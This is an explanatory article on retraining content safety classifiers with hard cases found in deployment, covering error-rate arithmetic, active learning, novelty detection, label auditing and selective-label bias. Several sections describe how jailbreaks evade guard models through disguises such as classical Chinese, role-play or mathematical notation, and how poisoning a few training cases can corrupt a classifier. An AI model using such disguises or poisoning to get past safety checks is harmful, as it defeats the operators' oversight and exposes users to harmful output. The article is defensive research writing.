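# Training content safety classifiers on hard examples flagged in deployment

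## What a content safety classifier does and why it needs new examples after release

A content safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, as allowed or harmful under a content policy. It runs beside the language model that writes the answers and is usually far smaller. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies runs in production. The paper gives the usual reason for having one: safety training inside the language model is expensive to update, and once a user gets around it, no other defense remains. A separate classifier adds a second barrier, and the operator can retrain it without changing the large model.

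### Inputs, outputs and thresholds

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a typical design. Its policy covers six types of harm, including hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. A request breaks the policy if it contains such content or tries to obtain it. An answer breaks the policy only through its own content, and the classifier uses the request only as context. A harmful request can therefore have a harmless answer, for example when the language model declines it. To handle such cases, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trains a classifier to give three labels per exchange: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer refuses or complies.

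Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single one that evaluates both together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a version of its classifier that checks each token (a word or a piece of one) as the language model produces it, so the operator can stop an answer partway through.

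A classifier learns most of what it knows about a content policy from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train a traditional classifier to distinguish thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden content, without ever showing it the written policy. If the policy changes, they need to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. The model OpenAI released with that post instead reads a policy that the operator supplies at the time of use and reasons about it before deciding. This avoids retraining but takes time and computing power. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better, so there is still a need for labelled examples.

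Underneath the label there is normally a number. ShieldGemma answers a question about the policy with Yes or No, and its developers turn the likelihoods of those two words into a probability of harm. Leaving out two tuning constants, which drop out at the settings they used in their tests, the formula is

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The operator picks a threshold $\tau$, and the classifier marks every input with $p \ge \tau$ as harmful. Many guard models output only a label, so the operator cannot adjust the threshold. *TWGuard* (2026) avoids this limit by computing a score from the probability of the first token.

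*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) gives a complete decision rule for a small Bangla classifier. The system refuses a request if its harm score is at least 0.43. Below that score, it sends the request to review if the classifier's uncertainty (one minus the probability of its top label) is at least 0.45, and otherwise lets it through. Operators who want to catch more harmful requests can use a second harm threshold of 0.35. Different harms may also need different thresholds. In *PGuard* (2026), the calibrated thresholds for a single version of the classifier range from 10% in one category to 99% in another.

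### What the error rates mean on real traffic

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its recall, the share of harmful inputs that it catches (also called the true positive rate), is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly marks as harmful, is 1%. Those figures sound respectable. They give these counts:

| | Marked harmful | Let through | Total |
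|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of inputs marked harmful that actually are harmful, here 800 out of 10,790, or about 7%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.14. Some papers, such as *TRACE* (2026), also report the false negative rate, the share of harmful inputs the classifier misses, which is 20% here. Accuracy is not useful here because a classifier that never marked anything would be right on 99.9% of requests, compared with 99% for this one.

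One harmful request in a thousand is a reasonable assumption, since some kinds of sensitive message are even rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages call for care and don't necessarily break a policy, but the same arithmetic applies. At 0.01%, the imaginary classifier would catch 80 messages and wrongly flag 9,999, a precision below 1%. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

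Most inputs that the classifier marks as harmful are therefore harmless. If an operator retrained the classifier on all 10,790 marked requests as examples of harm, more than nine in ten of those labels would be wrong.

Published scores are rarely this low, mostly because test sets contain a much larger share of harmful content than live traffic does. In *ShieldGemma*'s own test set, 2,671 of the 4,500 examples are harmless and the rest, about 41%, are harmful. On that mix, the same hypothetical classifier, which catches 80% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, has a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.88.

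*TWGuard* reports from field experience that false positives can badly degrade what users get and that they raise maintenance costs. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an example. The day after Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the writer asked it "What is protein?" and set off the safety filters. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

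One way to handle low precision is to check suspicious exchanges again before blocking them. Anthropic uses a first stage that needs little compute to screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage leads to some extra computing instead of a refusal. Over a month of live traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. In the worked example, that rate would mean about 500 wrong marks instead of 9,990, and a precision of about 62% if recall stayed at 80%. Recall might well fall, since requiring stronger evidence before blocking usually lets more harm through.

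### Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate

Lowering a classifier's threshold raises its recall, so a recall figure alone means very little. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three classifiers on medical questions. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation model blocked only 46% of the harmful questions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. If those rates held on traffic with one harmful request in a thousand, OpenAI's model would have by far the highest precision despite its low recall, at about 32%, compared with 7% for ShieldGemma and 1.5% for Llama Guard.

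F1 also depends on the threshold. Qwen3Guard sorts inputs into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides how to count the middle group. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the largest version has an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) on the Aegis test set if controversial requests count as unsafe, and 76.0 if they count as safe. On another test set, ToxicChat, the same model scores higher if they count as safe (82.8) than if they count as unsafe (68.9).

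A fairer comparison measures recall at the same false positive rate. This means setting each classifier's threshold $\tau_\alpha$ so that $\text{FPR}(\tau_\alpha) = \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a small rate that the service can tolerate. Na compared two classifiers this way. LeanGuard is an encoder with 395 million parameters that reads the whole text at once and outputs only labels. The other is a reasoning classifier, about three times the size, that writes out a chain of reasoning before its verdict. LeanGuard's average F1 score on public test sets is 82.90, and the reasoning classifier's is 82.05. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, LeanGuard catches 44.8% of harmful inputs, while the reasoning classifier catches 10.1%.

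The likely cause is that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1. If many harmless inputs score 0.99, as the harmful ones do, no threshold can separate the two groups. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) traced the score of one harmless request while a model reasoned about it, and the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%.

Na's two classifiers differ in architecture, size and pretraining as well as in whether they reason, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them. The Apple study by Chegini and colleagues isolates the effect of reasoning better because it compares the two modes on one base model. Recall at a 1% false positive rate was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At its default threshold, the reasoning version had a much higher recall of 76.9%, but it also wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless inputs, a rate few public services could tolerate.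 Reasoning did improve overall accuracy in these tests. A retrained classifier can therefore have higher average accuracy or F1 but lower recall at the one threshold the service will use.

A classifier can be good at ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones and still have a badly placed threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking of the classifiers it compared, but a lower F1 than a rival on two sets of requests. An operator can fix a bad threshold by moving it, but fixing bad ranking requires more training, which takes examples.

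### Two kinds of failure after release

Developers typically train a classifier once and freeze it, but the requests it screens keep changing. Ming and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that this causes.

Some hard examples have a harmful aim that training covered, but express it in an unfamiliar form. Sangfor's classifier received familiar harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, framed as role-play or expressed in mathematical symbols. More ordinary changes in wording also matter. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), all four classifiers marked fewer requests as harmful when the phrasing was softer but the intent was the same.

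The other is new harm in ordinary wording, on a topic that the training data never covered or that a regulator has only just restricted. Sangfor's cases include requests for help with gambling and misinformation that reads as plain text. A tool that flags odd-looking inputs tends to miss these, so operators often learn of them from customers.

Moving the threshold is a poor remedy for either disguised requests or new topics. If the classifier gives a disguised request the same low score as thousands of innocent ones, a threshold low enough to catch it will block the innocent ones too. The classifier has to learn a distinction it lacks. For a disguise, the training examples must show that a harmful request is still harmful in the new form and that the form alone is harmless, since people also write innocent things in classical Chinese. For a new topic, they must show which requests to block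 and which to allow, for example by distinguishing helping somebody gamble from helping somebody stop.

Unfamiliar inputs can also cause false positives. Ming and colleagues found that a deployed classifier sometimes tends to label nearly everything in a new category harmful, including ordinary requests. Preliminary experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) suggest a similar remedy. The developers reduced false positives by retraining with added categories of harmless content that the previous version had tended to refuse.

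### Hard examples and the loop

A hard example is one that the current classifier gets wrong, or gets right only with low confidence. Difficulty therefore depends on both the text and the classifier. A role-play request that one version misclassifies may be easy for the next, which may in turn get wrong something the earlier version handled. Hard examples gathered for one version thus start to go out of date as soon as the operator releases another. Sangfor's system uses the deployed version to determine which new examples are difficult. After each update, it also recalculates its cut-off for novelty, so that a category the classifier has learned no longer counts as new.

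Low confidence is only a partial guide to which examples need human labels, because confident scores can also be wrong. *ShieldGemma* favoured examples with scores near 0.5 for human labelling, but also kept 10% of the examples with confident scores in case they were wrong.

A flagged case is an input from live use that a person, a rule or another model has marked as a likely classifier error. It differs from a hard example because inspection may show that the classifier made no error, and a hard example may go unflagged.

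People, rules or other models flag likely errors in live traffic, and reviewers confirm and label them. Developers generate many training examples from the few confirmed cases, including harmless look-alikes, and mix in easier and older material so that the classifier doesn't get worse at cases it already handles well. They retrain the classifier, test it at the false positive rate required in deployment, and release it. The process then repeats, because the new version makes errors of its own.

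## How errors are found and labelled in live use

The most direct way to find a classifier's errors is to have people read a random sample of live requests, but this is too slow for rare harms. Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017% (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2023). Someone who read 10,000 random prompts could expect to find about four with self-harm content and two with hateful threats, and the classifier might already label all six correctly. Operators therefore need a way to choose which requests to read.

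### OpenAI's active learning loop

Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to pick the examples that people label next. The loop starts with a large random draw from production traffic. The team masks details that could identify a person and scores every sample with the latest classifier. Three selection rules then run side by side:

- One picks at random, so that part of the new data keeps the mix of real traffic.
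- Another picks from samples that score above a threshold in some category and are therefore likely to be harmful.
- The last picks samples with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.

The team then pools the selections, groups them by metadata, and weights each group in proportion to the square root of its size. If one group has 10,000 samples and another has 100, this reduces the ratio between them from 100:1 to 10:1.

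The team ran the loop twice from the same 6,000 labelled public examples, once with these rules and once with purely random selection. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production samples, chose about 2,000 for labelling and retrained the classifier. About 40% of the actively selected samples contained some kind of undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Depending on the category, active selection found between 10 times (sexual content involving minors) and 22 times (hateful threats) as many examples as random selection. A batch of 2,000 actively selected samples would contain about 13 hateful threats, while a random batch would contain fewer than one. The classifier trained on actively selected samples also improved more in every category.

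These multipliers measure the increase in harmful examples found, not in classifier errors found. A harmful sample that the classifier already scores at 0.98 counts toward the 40%, but the classifier learns little from it. A harmful request that scores near 0 can be selected only through the random share, where such requests are as rare as they are in live traffic. Markov and colleagues call their strategy quite simple, and computing limits kept them from also selecting for variety.

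Their loop dealt mainly with rare content, while much of the later work deals with people who keep changing their wording to get past the classifier. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

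Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as having people label everything. The jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's new ones were similar enough to the old ones for the detector to label them correctly. They assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, and they warn that the method fails on completely new attacks. If that's right, human attention is most useful for new kinds of error, which the old scores are worst at finding.

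People also have to find fewer cases than before. Sangfor's system, SESG, starts an update from about 30 confirmed examples, because language models write the rest of the training data.

### Reports from users and customers

User reports and appeals mostly catch false positives, because people notice when a harmless question is refused. A user who gets a harmful answer past the classifier usually wanted it and has no reason to complain, so reports of missed harm have to come from other people, such as a victim, a parent or an employee who reads the logs. Even for false positives the count is unreliable, since many users rephrase the question or leave without reporting it, and some appeal against correct refusals.

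Business customers are better placed to notice missed harm because they can see their own service's traffic and know which topics matter to it. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that noticed the classifier letting through requests for help with gambling. But a customer finds only what it looks for, and only after the classifier has let it through. An operator with no bank among its clients might have learned about the gambling requests much later.

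Sangfor relies on its blue team, the staff who defend its systems, to find new disguises. They gather techniques from client feedback, internal attack exercises, recent papers and security forums, then write a description of each with at least 30 examples. Ming and colleagues chose people for this because disguises vary too much for reliable automatic detection. The blue team may learn of some techniques before they appear in the company's own traffic.

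### Low-confidence cases and second opinions

Sending low-confidence cases to human reviewers is easy to set up, since the classifier already produces the score. It catches requests near the boundary of the policy, where a small change in the classifier can flip the verdict. It misses confident errors, which well-disguised harmful requests tend to produce. People also disagree about some cases that score near 0.5, so reviewing them can show that the policy is unclear without settling the label.

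A stronger model can find some of the confident errors. The operator runs both models on the same traffic, which takes more computing, and sends human reviewers the cases where their outputs differ. *Lattice* (2026) presents a framework that keeps improving a guardrail after release through risk assessment and adversarial testing. Ming and colleagues object that it relies on an external classifier to locate the gaps, so it cannot find attacks that this classifier also misses. The objection applies whenever a second model is used to find errors, and it is most serious when the two models were trained on similar data.

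Piet and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing what a prompt does. Their monitor separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful question inside it, combines the jailbreak with other questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the detector retrained weekly, but it found some new types of attack that the detector missed. Because the monitor raises false alarms, they suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts and doubt that it suits automatic retraining.

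Anthropic's two-stage screening builds a second opinion into the live system. In the version that its 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, the first stage is a linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

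$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and 0.05% of all exchanges were marked for refusal. An earlier version of the system, which used a small language model as its first stage, escalated about 10%. The probe also complements the external classifier in the second stage, because their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two external classifiers.

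The paper does not report retraining on escalated traffic, although the 54,500 exchanges that the second stage clears seem like a ready source of hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. It describes training on synthetic data and mentions keeping some attack testers' exchanges out of training, which implies that others were included. It lists data "more representative of production traffic" among possible future improvements. Anthropic's shorter account also mentions automated attack testing and targeted examples as future work, but not learning from escalated exchanges. The paper is therefore good evidence for using the cascade to screen traffic, but not for using it to collect training cases.

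If an operator did use it that way, the cases would include the probe's false alarms but not its misses, because the second stage never receives the 94.5% of exchanges that the probe lets through. Sending the second stage a small random share of those exchanges would reveal some of the misses.

### Detectors of unusual inputs

Another approach ignores the verdict and looks for requests unlike anything in the training data. SESG does this with a novelty score. It first turns each conversation $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the 10 nearest training examples, $N_{10}(x)$, and averages their cosine distances from the conversation:

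$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N_{10}(x)} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr)$$

The system sets the threshold by computing the same score for each training example against all the others and taking the 99th percentile. It keeps live conversations that score above the threshold and groups similar ones into clusters. It sends only clusters of at least 30 conversations to the blue team.

Suppose the threshold is 0.30, and a request for betting advice has cosine similarities of 0.66, 0.64, 0.63, 0.61, 0.60, 0.60, 0.59, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.54 to its 10 nearest training examples. The mean similarity is 0.60, so the novelty score is 0.40. The table compares betting advice with two other invented topics.

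| Topic of the conversations | Mean similarity | Novelty score | Similar conversations above 0.30 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank account | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | Nothing |
| Betting advice | 0.60 | 0.40 | 34 | The cluster goes to the blue team |
| Rules for beekeeping | 0.55 | 0.45 | 12 | Nobody reviews it yet |

The beekeeping questions have the highest score but are harmless. If their number grew to 30, the blue team would review them and judge them "a harmless change in what people ask about". The other possible judgements are "a new type of harm" and "noise".

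The minimum cluster size keeps this workable, because even if live traffic had exactly the same mix as the training data, about 1% of it would exceed the threshold, or 10,000 conversations in every million. However, harms too rare to form a cluster of 30 are never sent to a person by this route. The score also ignores labels, so a request for betting advice could score low because the training set contains many harmless discussions of gambling, even though the classifier wrongly treats the request as one of them. Ming and colleagues present the score as an addition to customer reports and don't break down the threats they handled by how each was found, so the score's contribution is hard to judge.

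Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, leave people out of this step. Their classifier is a small GPT-2 model, and its detector works on the model's own internal representation of a request, $f(x)$. It measures how far this lies from the average safe example and from the average unsafe one:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely the training examples spread in each direction. This measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to differences in directions where examples normally vary a lot. The system treats a request as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and automatically updates the classifier only if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold.

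Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 disguised requests of ten known types and 954 plainly worded ones. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of training scores, the detector found 95.5% of the disguised requests, and 96.8% of the requests it flagged were disguised. Those figures imply about 33 false alarms among the plainly worded requests, or 3.5%. At that rate, a million such requests would trigger about 35,000 unwanted updates.

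The updating experiment avoided this problem because it used only disguised requests that the detector had correctly identified, all known to be harmful. In live use, a person or a system still has to supply the label. The test also included no harmless requests in unusual forms, such as an innocent message in cipher, so it can't show whether the system would learn to block requests just for their form.

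Detectors can also miss harmful text in ordinary wording. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six new threats. On two of them, misinformation about territory and about physical harm, the detector flagged nothing and the classifier never adapted. On the other four, it marked 20% to 60% of the training batch as unusual. That range is hard to read as a detection rate because about half of each batch was harmless by design. The test also calls for some caution because Ming and colleagues developed a competing system. Their result on misinformation is more convincing because AdaptiveGuard's design makes it likely. Yang and colleagues trained the model partly to separate plain text from 17,176 jailbreak prompts, so what it marks as unusual probably depends heavily on disguise. SESG compares meanings, which gives it a better chance of detecting a new topic.

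### How labels go wrong

A flag only selects an example for review, and the people who then label it make mistakes too. Vague instructions are a common cause. Markov and colleagues found that annotators fell back on their own judgement when the instructions were imprecise, and the inconsistent labels hindered the classifier's training. The team held regular sessions on borderline cases and on disagreements between outside annotators and internal auditors, then rewrote the instructions with more examples.

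When Sangfor's blue team confirms a new threat, it writes down the boundary between text that breaks the policy and text that doesn't. The gambling policy covers text that advances gambling, such as a guide to betting systems, but allows text that only mentions it, such as an analysis of betting for anti-fraud work. Ming and colleagues report that without this boundary, a model asked only whether a text is harmful tends to flag both a betting guide and a warning against gambling, or to clear both.

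Tired reviewers produce errors that are harder to notice. Random audits hardly help because most live content is safe. An annotator who stopped reading and marked everything safe would still agree with a careful auditor on about 96.6% of OpenAI's random samples, because that share of them was safe. For each category, Markov and colleagues instead audit 10 samples that annotators labelled as undesired and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%. They then calculate F1 against the auditor's labels. An annotator who marked everything safe would get an F1 of zero in any category where the auditor found undesired content.

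They also search the existing training data for bad labels. They split it into two halves, train a model on each, and use each model to score the other half. They flag examples where the model's prediction differs from the label, and auditors check a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the checked examples are mislabelled, annotators relabel the whole flagged set. This should work well for scattered labelling errors. It would probably miss a mistake that most annotators share, because both models would learn it and their predictions would match the bad labels.

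Privacy limits how much outsiders can check this work. OpenAI masked personal details in its samples before scoring them and, for privacy and legal reasons, did not release its test set of production traffic. Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test on real traffic from model providers, but privacy restrictions prevented this, so they combined public chat records with archived jailbreaks.

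### Keeping poisoned cases out of training

Some wrong labels are deliberate. People can report harmless content to get it blocked, or send misleading requests in the hope that the operator will train on them. *WAPP* (2026) addresses the same problem in web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, where anyone who can send traffic can influence what the firewall learns. It filters out untrusted traffic before the learning starts. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data can badly corrupt a content safety classifier that its operator keeps retraining on new jailbreaks.

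Checking flagged cases early is more valuable when a few of them will be used to generate many training examples, a step called expansion. SESG expands about 30 confirmed examples into roughly 4,000, or more than 130 for each original. A bad case among the 30 can therefore affect far more of the training data than one bad label in an ordinary dataset. It is also much easier to catch before expansion, while a person can still read the whole set.

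Sangfor has a person confirm the starting examples for each update, although the rest normally runs automatically. Ming and colleagues accept the extra work because they argue that the check keeps those examples clean and makes the loop hard to poison. The argument is sensible, but they don't report testing the design against a deliberate poisoning attempt. The weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues studied has no such check, so its good results depend on their assumption that attackers aren't trying to influence the detector.

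## What deployment feedback leaves out

Checking flagged cases doesn't correct the errors that nobody flags. In a typical moderation system, the classifier escalates suspicious items to human reviewers and passes the rest, very few of which reviewers read. The classifier therefore determines which items people later check and label, which is known as selective feedback. Reviewers correct its false alarms, but a harmful request that scores 0.02 passes and probably never gets labeled, so the harmful items the classifier most confidently passes rarely become training data.

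Medicine has the same problem. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who already seem ill, they don't learn how many ill patients they sent home. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this "verification bias" to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983, and its machine-learning counterpart, "selective labels", to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017.

Operators lose some cases even after collecting them. According to *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), quality filters on training data in video moderation suppress the noisy, rare examples that a model needs in order to learn where the policy boundary lies.

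### How a blind spot can become permanent

*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a lender that finds out whether customers repay only if it lends to them. If its model wrongly rejects a group of good customers, the lender never sees them repay, and nothing corrects the model. A content safety classifier makes the equivalent mistake when it passes a harmful request, because it never receives the label that would expose the error.

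Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that for a simple family of models this can go on forever. In their example, one kind of item makes up 10% of traffic and shares no features with the rest. The model ought to mark it, but only just, since its true score exceeds the threshold by a small margin $\tau$. The model has to estimate that score from $n$ labelled examples with random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the estimate lands on the wrong side of the threshold is

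$$P(\text{estimate} < \text{threshold}) = \Phi(-\tau\sqrt{n})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 25 examples and a margin of 0.2, that is $\Phi(-1)$, or about 16%. In those unlucky cases the model passes every later item of this kind and gets no more labels for it. More traffic only adds more misses.

A classifier built on a language model shares many features across topics, so labels on other requests can still shift its score for the neglected kind of request. That should make permanent blind spots rarer than the theorem suggests. Shared features probably help least with disguised requests, which have little in common with the harmful requests that reviewers see.

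The early remedy, "apple tasting", was to mark some passed items at random, less often as time went on. It doesn't always pay off. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of spam filtering in which it did worse than simply retraining on whatever labels came in. Their own method marks an item when

$$\mu(x^\top\beta) + \rho\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x} > c$$

The first term is the predicted score and $c$ is the threshold. The matrix $A$ summarizes the examples labelled so far, so the square root is large for an item unlike any of them, and $\rho$ sets its weight. An unfamiliar item can therefore go to review despite a low score. Pacchiano and colleagues do something similar for neural networks. They temporarily give new items the favourable label, retrain on those labels too, and act on the retrained model's decisions.

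Such optimism leads to more false acceptances, according to *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023). For a lender, these are bad loans. The operator of a content safety classifier can instead have reviewers read a random sample of the requests it passed, without blocking them. This audit takes reviewers' time, and privacy rules may restrict it, but it doesn't change the service that users get.

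### Estimating the miss rate from an audit

Suppose a classifier escalates 10,000 of 100,000 items, and reviewers find that 600 of them are harmful. It passes the other 90,000. Reviewers audit a random 1% of those, or 900 items, and find that 9 are harmful.

| | Items | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Each one represents | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 10,000 | 10,000 | 600 | 1 item | 600 |
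| Passed | 90,000 | 900 | 9 | 100 items | 900 |

Each audited item represents 100 passed ones, so the 9 harmful items found in the audit mean the classifier probably missed about 900. The estimated miss rate is 900/1,500, or 60%. Counting only the labelled items gives a rate of 9/609, or about 1.5%, and this raw rate falls when the operator audits less. With an audit of 0.1%, reviewers would expect to find about one harmful item, and the raw rate would be below 0.2% with no change in the classifier.

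This correction is called inverse-propensity weighting. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PINSIEVE*, use it to evaluate a content-quality system at Pinterest. In slightly simplified notation, their estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{miss rate}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in P \cap O} y_i/q_i}{\sum_{i \in O} y_i/q_i}$$

$O$ is the set of labelled items and $P$ is the set of passed items. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the probability that the item would get a label. In the example, $q_i$ is 1 for escalated items and 0.01 for passed ones. The operator has to record these probabilities at the time, and whether each label came from an escalation or an audit.

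An estimate based on nine cases is rough. A standard 95% interval for a count of 9 runs from about 4.1 to 17.1, which corresponds to between 410 and 1,710 missed items and a miss rate between 41% and 74%. This rules out a miss rate of 1.5%, but the same audit could easily fail to detect a drop in the miss rate from 60% to 50% after retraining. Even if all 900 audited items had been harmless, the classifier could still have missed about 300 harmful ones, a third of the total.

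Narrowing the interval requires many labels. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many randomly sampled items must be labeled to estimate a share to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence. If 1% of passed items are harmful, the number is 9,508. In the example, that is more than a tenth of the passed items, and labeling them would narrow the estimated miss rate to roughly 55–64%. If 0.1% are harmful, which is closer to the rates in real chatbot traffic, the number is 95,941.

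Reviewers' own mistakes matter more than usual here. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of harmless items would report about nine harmful ones in an audit of 900 even if there were none. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a correction for this. If $m$ is the measured share of harmful items, $f$ the labeller's false positive rate and $r$ its recall, the true share is

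$$\theta = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

With $m$ at 1%, $f$ at 0.5% and $r$ at 90%, the true share is about 0.56%. The classifier would then have missed about 500 items, and its miss rate would be 46%, assuming the labels on escalated items are right. With only nine cases, it's easier to have a second person read them all.

### Auditing more where errors are likely

A purely random audit uses most of its labels on obviously harmless items. Wei and colleagues instead use a separate classifier to sort passed items into bins by score. They label a small pilot sample from each bin, use more of the remaining labels on large bins that mix harmful and harmless items, and weight the results by bin size. A bad sorting classifier makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still supply the labels.

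A simple keyword filter screened 1.7 million news comments with almost 95% accuracy but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. In a test on these comments, the best version of a method for measuring such misses needed about half as many labels as random sampling. On six Reddit communities, the saving in labels was between 15% and 42%.

Pinterest goes further in its daily measurements of how often users see content that breaks its policies. Dobi and colleagues sample items in proportion to a weight

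$$w = C^{\nu}(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C$ is the number of views and $s$ is a risk score from existing safety models. The exponents control how strongly each one counts. In production, where both exponents are 1, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection, even one with a risk score near zero. Without it, the method would fail for the misses that matter most, because weighting can't correct for a kind of item that reviewers never see. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that in training, too, standard corrections for biased samples often can't fix selective labels, because past decisions hide the outcomes of some cases.

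Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate unstable, because the rare harmful item with a low score gets a large weight when it turns up in the audit. If an operator audited low-scoring items at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a single miss there would add 1,000 to the estimated total, more than all the misses in the worked example. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights, which steadies the estimate but tends to understate confident misses. Keeping a reasonable share of the audit fully random seems safer when the aim is to find those misses.

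User reports can't replace the audit, but they can show that a classifier is worse than its operator claims. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that confirmed reports put a floor under the number of misses and so a ceiling on recall. If the classifier caught $T$ harmful items and reports confirmed $C$ misses,

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{T}{T + C}$$

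If reports had confirmed 50 misses in the worked example, recall would be at most 600/650, or 92%, whereas the audit estimate is 40%. This upper bound holds regardless of who chooses to report, provided the reports are genuine and $T$ includes everything the operator caught by other routes. But a low number of reports doesn't show that the classifier works well. At Pinterest, the measured share of views going to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

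### Retraining on selective feedback at Pinterest

PinSieve, the system that Gao and colleagues describe, detects one kind of low-quality content in images and their accompanying text. Cheaper models handle the easy cases first. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters scores the rest, passing items below a threshold and escalating the others to people. Pinterest put PinSieve into production after a three-week trial alongside the previous system. PinSieve passed 41.99% of the items it received, compared with 20.48% for the previous system, and its estimated miss rate was slightly lower, at 13.18%. Review productivity rose by 25.7%, costs fell by 16.2%, and results arrived the same day instead of the next.

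The improvement also left Pinterest with fewer reviewer labels to learn from. Reviewers had been seeing about 80% of these uncertain items by default, and now they saw 58%. Labels for the rest come mainly from audits. A separate module sorts the misses found in audits by likely cause, such as a badly calibrated score, a failure to perceive something in the image, or an ambiguous policy. Retraining alone won't fix an ambiguous policy, which needs rewriting.

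Gao and colleagues then compared ways of choosing past examples to put back into training, a practice called replay. They simulated monthly retraining over six months of production data. Each month, they chose 50,000 past examples, trained the previous month's model further on them, and tested the result on the following month's data.

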